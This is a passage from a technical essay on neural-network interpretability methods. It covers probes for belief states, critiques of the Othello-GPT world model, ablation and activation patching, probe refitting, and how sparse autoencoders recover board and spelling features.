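In Othello the moves determine the board, but in other cases the tokens so far are compatible with several states, as in the half-finished sentence about the band and the party. The best predictor then needs a probability for each possible state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024).

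One of their examples is a process that repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1, and a random bit. It has three hidden states. S₀ always emits 0 and moves to S₁, S₁ always emits 1 and moves to S_R, and S_R emits either bit with equal probability and moves back to S₀. (A process like this, with hidden states that emit visible tokens, is a hidden Markov model.) An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle gives each state a probability of 1/3. The rule for updating a belief η after a token x is

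η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that one state emits x and moves to another. The denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the first token is 0. S₀ always emits 0, S_R emits it half the time, and S₁ never does, so their weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The process then moves from S₀ to S₁ or from S_R to S₀. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives S₁ a probability of 2/3 and S₀ a probability of 1/3.

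| Tokens seen | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

A program can compute the belief exactly from the tokens, but it can't determine the hidden state. A probe scored against the hidden state would make many errors even if the model tracked the belief perfectly.

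Shai and colleagues tested this on a different process with three hidden states, whose possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They trained a transformer on the process's output and fitted a linear map from the final layer's activations to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared clearly in the map's output, and it emerged gradually over training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the middle of the triangle. These results make it unlikely that the regression produced the shape by itself.

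Another process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. Some beliefs about this process differ but give the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues could not recover the beliefs from the final layer, but they succeeded when they joined the activations of all the layers into a single vector. The final layer only has to support the next prediction, so the network can lose distinctions there that it held in earlier layers. Someone who probed only the final layer might have concluded that the model didn't track the beliefs.

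### Two rulebooks in one model

A label can also be ambiguous because the same moves lead to different boards under different rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models the size of Othello-GPT on mixtures of ordinary Othello and one variant.

In one variant, the rules are the same but the tokens for the squares are scrambled. The probe directions for the two games were no more alike than chance, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 would mean identical directions). Yet a single rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. The model had learned nearly the same arrangement of directions for both games, but one was rotated relative to the other. A probe trained on one game would therefore be useless on the other, even though the model represents the board in both.

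In a second variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. Many lists of moves are legal in both games but produce different boards, so a program needs to be given the rules before it can compute the board. The model has to divide its predictions between the two games. Probes could read the variant's board even on squares where the two games' boards differed, though less accurately as the game went on. From layer 5 onwards, another probe estimated the probability of each game with about 90 per cent accuracy.

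A third variant removes trapped discs from the board and has much looser rules about where a player may move. Out of 20 million random games of this variant, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. On move sequences that were legal in both games, the probe for the variant's board fell to about 67 per cent accuracy at layer 5, while the probe for the ordinary board stayed at about 99 per cent. The variant's board is still well defined for these sequences, and the same probe did well on typical games of the variant. The most likely explanation is that the model mostly stops tracking this board when the moves look like ordinary Othello, because tracking it would hardly ever improve a prediction.

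### One board by two routes

A probe can also succeed on a model that doesn't treat the variable as a single state. If two openings lead to the same position with the same player to move, they allow the same continuations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's predictions reflect this. They sampled continuations from the model after one opening and checked whether it gave every move in them at least 1 per cent probability after the other opening. For pairs of different boards, they measured how well the model distinguished the continuations that only one board allows. They also replaced some of the model's moves with other legal ones, which they call detours, and counted how many games remained legal to the end.

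| Test | Championship model | Synthetic model |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same continuations | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Different boards, share of differences found | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, no detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% random detours | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Legal games, 10% random detours | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The score of 0.00 comes from a strict test, in which a single mismatch in 30 sampled continuations counts as a complete failure for that pair of openings. The championship model also learned what strong players do as well as what the rules allow, and the order of the moves may be evidence about the players even when the board is the same. The failures on detours are harder to explain away, because every replacement move was legal and a model that kept an accurate board and used it should have handled them.

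Vafa and colleagues write that the two models perform similarly on existing tests. That seems too strong, since Li and colleagues' non-linear probe already made more than five times as many errors on the championship model as on the other. But few people would have expected such a collapse from an accuracy of about 90 per cent.

Their other main example gives more reason to worry about probes. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, written as directions such as "north" and "east". For a model trained on random walks, a linear probe identified the current intersection 99 per cent of the time. Yet when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model treated them as equivalent in only half the cases. A probe can find what two activations have in common without showing how else they differ, and the model's predictions may also depend on those differences.

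The synthetic Othello-GPT, the version that most later work uses, passes all of these tests. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also defend the original finding in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features, with up to 99 per cent accuracy in a test that links features to the board without supervision. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one network, but it doesn't answer the objection about routes, because models can share board features and still respond differently to two move sequences that reach the same board.

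### A bag of heuristics

Sceptics can also accept that the board is readable but question how the model computes it. Lin and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), traced parts of the computation in the synthetic model and concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule, roughly, is that if A4 has been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. Such rules are sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. Lin and colleagues found no compact procedure that applies the same rule everywhere on the board, though they couldn't rule one out.

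The model is unlikely to replay the game as our program does. Which discs change colour depends on the board before the move, which depends on the move before that, and so on for up to 60 moves. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer would need about as many layers as moves to process them in order, and Othello-GPT has eight. Applying many local rules in parallel may be close to the best that such a network can do. If those rules together produce an accurate board, the probe is right about what the model represents, even though the model computes it differently from our program.

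The local rules matter more late in the game, when they break down. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the model often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. Their probes also become less accurate late in the game. They suggest that the model may use a simpler method at that stage, when most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the board representation in late positions still changed the predicted moves accordingly, so the model seems to use both methods. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability on illegal moves rises over the game to about 7 per cent at move 58, although the error rate for the top choice is only 0.01 per cent.

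Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that shallow heuristics and more principled mechanisms can coexist in one network, and that we should ask which of them the network uses for a given task. I find this question more useful than whether Othello-GPT "really" has a model of the board. Because a network can use both, an average probe score over whole games can hide the positions where the model relies on heuristics instead.

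### What a failed probe can mean

If a linear probe for a computed variable does no better on a trained network than on an untrained one, there are at least three possible explanations, and they require different checks.

**The probe is too weak.** It may have had too little training data, or we may have probed the wrong layer. This is the easiest explanation to test. If accuracy is still rising as we add data, we can't yet conclude anything about the model. We should also probe each layer, and all the layers joined together, as Shai and colleagues did.

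**The model may store the variable in another form.** We can choose a simple quantity that might be combined with the variable, such as whose turn it is, and train a separate linear probe for each value of that quantity. If these probes succeed where a single probe trained on all the data failed, the label is probably a product of that quantity and what the model stores, as colour is. A non-linear probe can find such cases without our having to guess the form, as long as we also run it on an untrained network for comparison. If the state is uncertain, the label should be a set of probabilities.

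**The variable is absent.** This is the hardest to establish, because the model could always store the variable in a form that we haven't tried. We can get evidence from the model's predictions on pairs of inputs that differ in the variable and have different correct continuations, but match on simpler cues. If the predictions differ in the right way, the network must compute the variable or something equivalent on those inputs, and the probe has missed it. If they don't, it is much more plausible that the variable is absent, at least for inputs of that kind.

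## If a variable can be read, does the model use it?

A probe can also succeed on information that the model doesn't use. For example, attention that averages over tokens leaves a trace of the nesting depth in the activations, whether or not any later layer uses it. To test whether the model depends on such a trace, researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses six grammatical properties that linear probes can read from its final layer. For each property, they removed every direction that the probes could use and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Removing parts of speech cut its accuracy from 94 to 62 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90. When they supplied the parts of speech again and retrained the output step,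 accuracy recovered fully, so the missing property accounts for most of the loss.

Removing information about phrase boundaries, however, did not lower BERT's accuracy, even though a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered BERT's accuracy. But Elazar and colleagues removed the information at the final layer, and an intervention can only test the computation that follows it. They suspect that BERT had finished using phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

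### Three ways to intervene

**Ablating a subspace.** Take r directions from a probe, make them perpendicular and of length one, and put them in the columns of a matrix U. The ablated activation is

h′ = h − UUᵀh

where UUᵀh is the part of h that lies along those directions. The model then carries on from h′. Deleting almost anything can hurt a network, so the comparison is with r random directions at the same layer. If the probe's directions cost far more than random ones, the model depends on something in them, though they may carry other information besides the variable. If they cost nothing, the variable may still be present in other directions.

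An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. Blocking an attention edge means setting one of these scores to minus infinity, which gives that earlier token a weight of zero and shares its weight among the others. If the model then fails, it needed something that reached it along that edge. The test doesn't show which variable it needed, because the edge can carry a token's type, position and depth together.

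**Activation patching** uses two runs on similar inputs, one clean and one corrupted. To corrupt the input, we might change the type of an opening bracket. We can then copy a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer, or copy a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean one was necessary.

Restoring a component in a corrupted run and corrupting it in a clean run can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why with two components, A and B. If the output needs both, restoring A in the corrupted run doesn't repair the output because B is still wrong, but corrupting A in the clean run breaks it. If either is enough, restoring A repairs the output and corrupting A leaves it intact. Real networks contain such backups.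 When researchers disable an attention head, another may take over part of its job, and one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite put the compensation at about 70 per cent. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that patching any one of several redundant parts can change a decision even though ablating any one of them does not.

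Patching only some directions of an activation can also mislead, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the type of bracket, but nothing downstream reads it. The second could change the output but is always 0. We then patch along the diagonal between them, from a run with activation (1, 0) into a run with activation (−1, 0). The runs differ by √2 along that diagonal, so the patch adds (1, 1), giving (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, which changes the output as if we had found where the network stores the bracket type. Makelov and colleagues found this effect in language models on two tasks. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to it than patches inside an MLP.

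The network also never produces the patched activation (0, 1) by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that are normally dormant.

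### Depth, distance and the top of the stack

Sharma and colleagues applied all three kinds of intervention to bracket strings. Their transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and learned to predict the next token in languages with 20 to 40 types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of 10 to 18. The main score, long-distance accuracy, covers closing brackets at least ten tokens after their matching opening brackets. Every main model scored 98 per cent or more.

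They probed for three variables. The stack top was perfectly readable in the base model, and at closing brackets the second layer put at least 98 per cent of its attention on it. Depth was moderately readable, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values. Distance, the number of steps between two brackets in the string's nesting tree, may not have been readable. Its correlation was 0.35, but its R² was −0.17, which means the probe's predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average.

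The interventions gave very different results. The first three rows come from the four harder languages and the last two from the base language.

| Intervention | Change in long-distance accuracy |
|---|---|
| Block attention to the true stack top | −0.967 |
| Block attention to a random token | −0.014 |
| Ablate depth | 0.000 |
| Ablate the distance probe's top two directions | 0.000 |
| Ablate two random directions | −0.197 |

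When the model could not attend to the stack top, its accuracy with 30 types of bracket fell from 99.8 per cent to about 3.3 per cent, which is what guessing would give. This fall to chance is convincing by itself, although the random edge is a weak comparison because it carries hardly any attention to begin with.

The distance probe's directions mattered less than random ones. The damage from ablating eight of them was 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random directions. Ablating 16 or 32 of the probe's directions did substantial damage (0.316 and 0.458), but ablating random subspaces of the same size was still worse.

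The result for depth is harder to interpret, because long-distance accuracy measures whether the model closes the right type of bracket, which depends on the top of the stack. If a model used depth only to decide whether the string may end or another bracket may open, cutting depth out would not lower this accuracy. Sharma and colleagues also fitted their probes to the output of the last layer. If they made the cut there too, it came after both attention steps and could not show whether attention had used depth.

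In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the query and key vectors of the second layer, which determine where attention goes. Attention to the stack top fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 directions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the geometry that had seemed unused. This makes sense as an algorithm, because the stack top is always the latest opening bracket that brought the string to its current depth. After `([]`, the depth is 1, and the last bracket to raise it to 1 was `(`. A head could find the right bracket by comparing depths and giving more weight to recent tokens. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the researchers give no figures for removing random directions from the query and key vectors, and removing random directions from the residual stream had been very damaging.

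Sharma and colleagues used patching to find where in the model an opening bracket's type reaches the position of its partner. They changed the bracket's type, then restored the clean activations at the partner's position one at a time. Restoring them before the second layer's attention recovered none of the lost performance, and restoring them afterwards recovered all of it. They point out that the full recovery is guaranteed, because no information moves between tokens after the last attention step. The informative result is the lack of recovery before that step, which shows that the type had not yet reached the partner's position.

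Not every network solves the task through this edge. One model they trained from a different random start reached similar accuracy with its specialised attention in the first layer. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that two-layer transformers trained on such strings do not typically concentrate their attention on the stack top, even when they predict almost perfectly. They also proved that uniform attention can be enough if the rest of the network compensates.

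Sharma and colleagues trained the same kind of network on subject–verb agreement to see whether the pattern extends beyond brackets. Each sentence came from a template with one subject, up to three prepositional phrases containing distracting nouns, and a marker where the verb belongs. In "the key to the cabinets", the verb must agree with "key". Accuracy was above 99 per cent however many distractors there were. Blocking the edge from the subject to the verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. In the fourth, some of the information passed through the first layer, and the network failed only when they blocked the edge in both layers.

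This is good evidence that one edge can carry a variable that the task needs. The test is less informative about variables that are readable but unused. Its example of such a variable is the number of distractors, and the evidence is that a probe for this number failed badly on sentences unlike its training data (R² of −12.3). That result measures how well the probe reads the variable, not whether the model uses it.

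### Refitting the probe

Sharma and colleagues also ablated the stack top from the residual stream, using the direction their probe had found. Accuracy fell much less than when they blocked the attention edge, probably because the ablation failed to remove the bracket's type. The output is computed from the residual stream alone, so the type must be there once attention has fetched it. Sharma and colleagues instead take the result to mean that the model uses the stack top in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream.

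Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, proposes a simple check for this:

1. Train a probe and record its accuracy.
2. Remove the probe's direction from the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, at the same layer.

If the new probe does as well as the old one, the variable is still there, so the model's performance after the ablation can't show whether the model needs it.

Jiang trained four-layer networks of several types on three computed variables: nesting depth, the parity of a string of bits (whether the number of ones so far is odd), and the running result of shuffling three objects. The networks had to output the variable at every token, so we know in advance that they need it. A sound test of necessity should detect this need at the layer that stores the information.

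Refitting the probes after removing one direction recovered almost all of their accuracy. Across all combinations of task, network and random start, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 cases. For depth in the transformer's first layer, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the ablation.

Suppose a network stores a variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy. The model's performance collapses if its later layers read the first copy, and doesn't change if they read the second. In both cases y is still in h, so neither result measures what the model would do without it.

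To remove more of the variable, Jiang used the same procedure as Elazar and colleagues. It repeatedly fits a probe and deletes the probe's direction from the activations, which had 128 dimensions, until no linear probe can beat chance or 100 directions have been deleted. Each loss below is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that was lost, averaged over four networks.

| Task and network | Directions removed | Loss from the probes' directions | Loss from random directions |
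|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 on average | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 on average | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Shuffling, transformer | 96 on average | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Depth, transformer | 32 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Depth, transformer | 100 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, carries a running state from token to token. On parity and shuffling, Jiang reports that removing a single direction had caused a loss of at most 4.9 per cent, so variables that looked unimportant turned out to be essential. An appendix gives single-direction losses of 19 and 32 per cent on parity. This weakens the contrast, but the gap between the probes' directions and random ones is still very large.

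An intervention should remove all of the variable and nothing else, but the last row shows that these goals can conflict. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores both and takes the harmonic mean, so an intervention that does nothing gets no credit for leaving everything else intact. Removing one direction leaves the variable readable, but removing 100 of the 128 does so much damage that performance falls by more than half even when the directions are random. The comparison at 32 directions is therefore more useful for depth. Removing 100 directions also failed to remove depth completely, since a fresh probe still identified it 31 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent by chance.

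Parity in one Mamba network is a rare example of a variable that can be read at a layer but isn't needed there. After Jiang removed 23 directions from that layer, a new probe for parity did no better than guessing, yet the network still solved the task. This result doesn't rule out a non-linear copy of parity in the layer.

Jiang's results show that an ablation that does not reduce performance is poor evidence that Sharma and colleagues' models don't use depth, unless a probe refitted after the ablation fails to recover it. Sharma and colleagues report no such check. Jiang's results do not show that these models use depth, since the models never had to output it.

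Removing a variable's direction can also do little damage at the layer where a probe reads the variable best. In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned to output depth, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, at 99 per cent, but removing its direction there reduced performance by only 0.7 per cent. Doing the same four layers earlier reduced performance by 46 per cent. In a patching test, copying the whole activation from a clean run at the second-to-last layer restored 98 per cent of the correct answer's lost score. That activation was therefore nearly sufficient for the answer, even though removing single directions near the end had done little damage.

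Jiang also probed for bracket depth in real Python functions. The program computed depth as opening minus closing brackets, including brackets in comments and quoted text, which don't really nest. A probe at the input layer, before most of the network had run, got 85.9 per cent of tokens right in Pythia-160M, a small open transformer, and 81.6 per cent in Mamba-130M. Jiang attributes these scores to the labels, because most code is shallowly nested and a probe can do well by guessing common depths. Giving every depth equal weight changed some scores by as much as 0.55. A high score in a middle layer would therefore be weak evidence that the model had computed anything. Testing such a result by ablation would also be hard, because later layers could recover much the same guess from the surrounding tokens.

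### Counters that the output has to read

In a third bracket study, removing a single direction ruined the model's performance. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, had trained one-layer transformers on strings that interleave several independent sets of brackets. In these languages `([)]` is legal because each type of bracket is matched separately, so a program needs only one counter per type. Probes could read the counters, but Tiwari and colleagues explicitly left open whether the model used them.

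Singh (2026) took up that question in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*. The probes' selectivity, their margin over probes trained on randomised labels, was 48.8 percentage points with one type of bracket, 68.7 with two, 83.6 with four and 85.8 with six. With several types, each figure is for one of the counters. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that counters are easier to read when there are more of them because each changes less often. Randomising the labels also breaks their link with the current token, so part of the margin may come from that token rather than from a count.

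Singh then removed the main direction of each probe from the final activations. The share of strings that the model handled without error fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. The share of individual tokens that it got right fell much less. These two drops are compatible because small error rates add up over a string. If a model is right on 95 per cent of tokens and its errors are independent, it gets about 8 per cent of 50-token strings entirely right.

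The model's task was to list every token that could legally come next. A closing bracket is legal only if its counter is above zero, so the output step has to distinguish zero from everything else. Singh applied the ablation just before that step and did not rerun the rest of the transformer, so the experiment shows that the output reads the counter along this direction, but not how the attention layer computes the count. The collapse also doesn't establish that no other encoding of the depth could compensate, although Singh infers this from it. In Jiang's example with two copies, if the output step reads only the first copy, performance collapses when that copy is deleted, even though the second survives.

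The score depended directly on depth in Singh's experiment but on the type of bracket in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, so the opposite results for depth do not contradict each other. For both tasks, we can use the program to work out which predictions should get worse if the model loses the variable.

### Knowing the right answer after an edit

A drop in accuracy is a crude result, since many kinds of damage can cause it. When a program can compute the variable, we can make a more specific prediction by changing one value in the program and seeing what the output should become.

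The string `([{` has depth 3 and stack top `{`. Suppose the language has a maximum depth of 4. If we change the stack top to `(` and leave the depth alone, the closing bracket should become `)`, and another bracket should still be able to open. If we instead raise the depth to 4 and leave the stack top alone, no further bracket should open, but the closing bracket should still be `}`. If an edit to the supposed depth direction also changes the type of closing bracket, that direction encodes more than depth.

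Researchers can use a program's outputs to search for a variable as well as to test for it. In distributed alignment search, which Grant and colleagues describe, they run the program with one variable changed and everything else the same, and use its output as the label. The method then learns which directions to patch so that the network gives the same output. The score is how often the patched network matches the program on new examples.

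*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that, without controlled supervision, we mostly cannot verify claims about what a model would have done on a particular input if its activations had been different. A program can provide that supervision for any number of inputs. But a correct change in the output doesn't prove that the model uses the variable, because the dormant coordinate in Makelov and colleagues' example would also produce one. The evidence is much stronger if the predictions that should stay the same do so and the edited activation resembles those the network produces on real strings with the new value.

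## Do sparse autoencoders recover the state of a board?

Every test so far started from a variable that researchers had already chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels, so it might find variables that nobody thought to look for, but this also makes it harder to tell whether it has found the right ones. With board games, researchers can check by training the SAE without any information about the board, then scoring its features against the board state.

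### What the SAE minimises

Karvonen and colleagues give the standard SAE in two lines. For an activation x,

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line, the encoder, computes the strength of every feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active with some positive strength. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each strength by the feature's direction, which is a column of W_d, and adds up the results. Training minimises the average over many activations of

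loss = ‖x − x̂‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of all the strengths. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. The columns of W_d must have length one. Otherwise the SAE could halve every strength and double every direction, which would cut the penalty without making anything sparser.

This penalty grows with the strength of the active features as well as their number, so it pushes the strengths below their best values. Karvonen and colleagues tried two remedies. A Gated SAE computes separately which features are on and how strong they are. Their own method, p-annealing, replaces the sum of the strengths with the sum of fᵖ and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. As p approaches zero, a weak feature adds almost as much to the penalty as a strong one, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features.

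### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on a chess model and more than 500 on Othello-GPT, using the residual stream after the sixth layer of each. Activations in both models have 512 dimensions, and the SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 features. The properties to find were the 768 combinations of square and chess piece and the 128 combinations of square and Othello disc. Both models track whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, so the researchers used only activations from just before White's moves.

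They count a feature i as "on" when its strength exceeds a fraction t of the highest strength it ever reaches. Write φᵢ for this yes-or-no signal and G for the set of properties. Their first score is

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g maxᵢ F1(φᵢ, g)

Coverage is the F1 score of the single best feature for each property, averaged over the properties. The researchers try ten values of t and keep the best result.

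Board reconstruction lets features work together. On 1,000 games, the researchers list every property that a feature indicates with a precision of at least 0.95. One feature can indicate several. On another 1,000 games they predict

P_g(x) = 1 if any feature listed for g is on, and 0 otherwise

and the score is the F1 between the predicted board and the real one, averaged over positions. Empty squares don't count. These are the best results:

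| | SAE on a random network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A more detailed table in the same paper lists the best chess scores as only 0.41 and 0.67, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Either way, the SAEs recovered much of the board state without labels and did far better on trained networks than on random ones, but they fell short of the probes.

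### Why the two scores come apart

Suppose there is a knight on f3 in 40 positions. Four features each fire on a different 10 of these positions and never fire by mistake. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Coverage uses the score of the best single feature, which is 0.40. Reconstruction predicts a knight on f3 whenever any of the four features is on. This is correct in all 40 positions, so the property is reconstructed perfectly.

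Karvonen and colleagues found many chess features of this kind. For example, a feature might activate only when there is a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3, but each piece is also on its square in many positions where the feature is inactive. Coverage can also be higher than reconstruction. For the property "the player to move could give check", the best coverage was 0.54 and the best reconstruction only 0.27, because few features reached the required precision.

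Reconstruction is the right score for testing whether the SAE has kept the information, but it relies on the board labels to determine which features belong together. Someone who studies an unfamiliar model has no such labels and usually inspects one feature at a time. If they find a feature that fires only when there is a knight on f3, they would naturally conclude that it detects knights on f3, and they couldn't tell from its firings that it misses 30 positions. Coverage is the more relevant score for this use.

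The Othello coverage is probably better than the published score of 0.52 suggests. Cao and colleagues reran the scoring code and noticed that it divides by 192 properties although it leaves out the 64 for empty squares, so the highest possible score is 128/192, or 0.667. If the 0.52 comes from the same calculation, the features' real average F1 is about 0.78, which is still well below the probes' score.

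Some properties are also predictable without any knowledge of the board. Early in a chess game, most pieces stand on their starting squares, so a token's position in the text is enough to guess much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore don't score pieces on their starting squares. When they included these pieces, the reconstruction score of an SAE on the first layer, where probes find very little of the board, rose from 0.01 to 0.52.

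Comparison with the random network reveals similar shortcuts among the strategic properties. An SAE trained on the random network reached a coverage of 0.93 for whether the player still has a queen, against 0.96 on the trained network. For "could give check", the two figures were 0.52 and 0.54, so the trained network's score is almost no evidence that the SAE found anything. For being in check, coverage was 0.13 on the random network and 1.00 on the trained one. However, chess notation marks a checking move with a plus sign, and the trained network may have learned to carry that symbol forward. A comparison with a random network can't rule this out.

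### Nine features out of 180

An earlier Othello experiment, which Cao and colleagues also cite, had much less encouraging results. The experimenters trained their own version of Othello-GPT and fitted linear probes for all 192 combinations of square and contents. The probes had an AUROC above 0.9 for every combination except the 12 involving the four central squares. In an SAE with 1,024 features, only 9 of these 180 combinations had an individual feature that passed the same threshold.

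All nine features indicated whether a square was empty, which is the easy part of the board state to recover. The best feature for a disc's owner reached 0.86, and it was for a corner, where discs never change colour. After readers suggested using separate weights for the encoder and decoder and looking at earlier layers, the number of features rose to 33.

Several explanations came up in the discussion that followed. The model was weak, and the SAE was trained on little data. About 5 per cent of the model's predictions were illegal, compared with 0.01 per cent for the original Othello-GPT. But another group reported very similar results with the original, so a weak model can't be the whole explanation. Information about single squares may also matter less in late layers, where the network mainly has to determine which moves are legal.

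The most interesting explanation is that the sparsity penalty favors features for combinations of squares. One feature in the experiment fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white. If such runs are common, using one feature for the run incurs a smaller penalty than using five features for its squares. An SAE might then learn "A and B" and "A without B" rather than A, even if the network represents A. If so, combinations of features should identify the board well even where single features fail. Karvonen and colleagues' reconstruction score of 0.95 is consistent with this, although their SAEs were also larger and had more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining features.

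Requiring an SAE to divide up the board as we do may be too strict. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* relaxes this requirement in a language task where GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. The paper uses labels to compute a supervised dictionary of features for the task. It then compares the SAE's features with this dictionary on how well they separate the relevant concepts and control the model's output, even if the two sets of features differ. By this standard, newer types of SAE were competitive with the supervised dictionary.

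We can also start from the features and look for a description of each. Zhang (2026) did this for a transformer trained on Othello with a 6 × 6 board. The features came from transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Zhang fitted a decision tree to each feature, using hand-written yes-or-no facts about the game, and measured how well the tree predicted when the feature fires. In the first layer, the tree's F1 score was above 0.99 for 58.1 per cent of features. With this method, a feature that represents a combination, such as the F2 to F6 run, can count as described if the tree can express that combination, but the method doesn't show whether the features jointly cover the board.

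### The feature for S that misses "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered an awkward consequence of the preference for combined features, using a spelling task. A token's first letter is a computable latent variable, because the model receives only the token's number but a program can look up the spelling. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and compared it with the closest feature in each SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. None of the SAEs matched the probes.

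In one SAE on layer 3, a feature for words that start with S had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell "short" and the S probe classified it correctly. A feature for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as the main feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

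Ablating the "short" feature damaged the model's spelling of the word far more than ablating any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the feature's direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the letter S from a feature that appears to be about a word. They call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed the general one.

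The loss function rewards absorption. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction w, where both have length one and are at right angles. The activation for "short" is then s + w. An SAE can reconstruct it perfectly in two ways:

| Dictionary | Features on for "short" | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| s and w | s at 1, w at 1 | 2 |
| s and (s + w)/√2 | (s + w)/√2 at √2 | 1.41 |

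The two dictionaries incur the same penalty on all other words with S. The second therefore has a lower total penalty, although its feature for S has an exception. This advantage depends on the hierarchy, because if w sometimes occurred without s, the combined direction would reconstruct those cases badly.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four planted directions in a 50-dimensional space. When the directions fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one direction (the specific one) could fire only together with another (the general one), the SAE absorbed the general direction into the specific one, and the general feature did not fire when the specific one was active.

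To measure absorption in real models, they look for words that the probe gets right while all the main features for the letter are silent. They count such a word as absorbed if one other feature dominates the ablation effects and its direction has some similarity to the probe. Then

absorption rate = absorbed words / words that the probe correctly identifies

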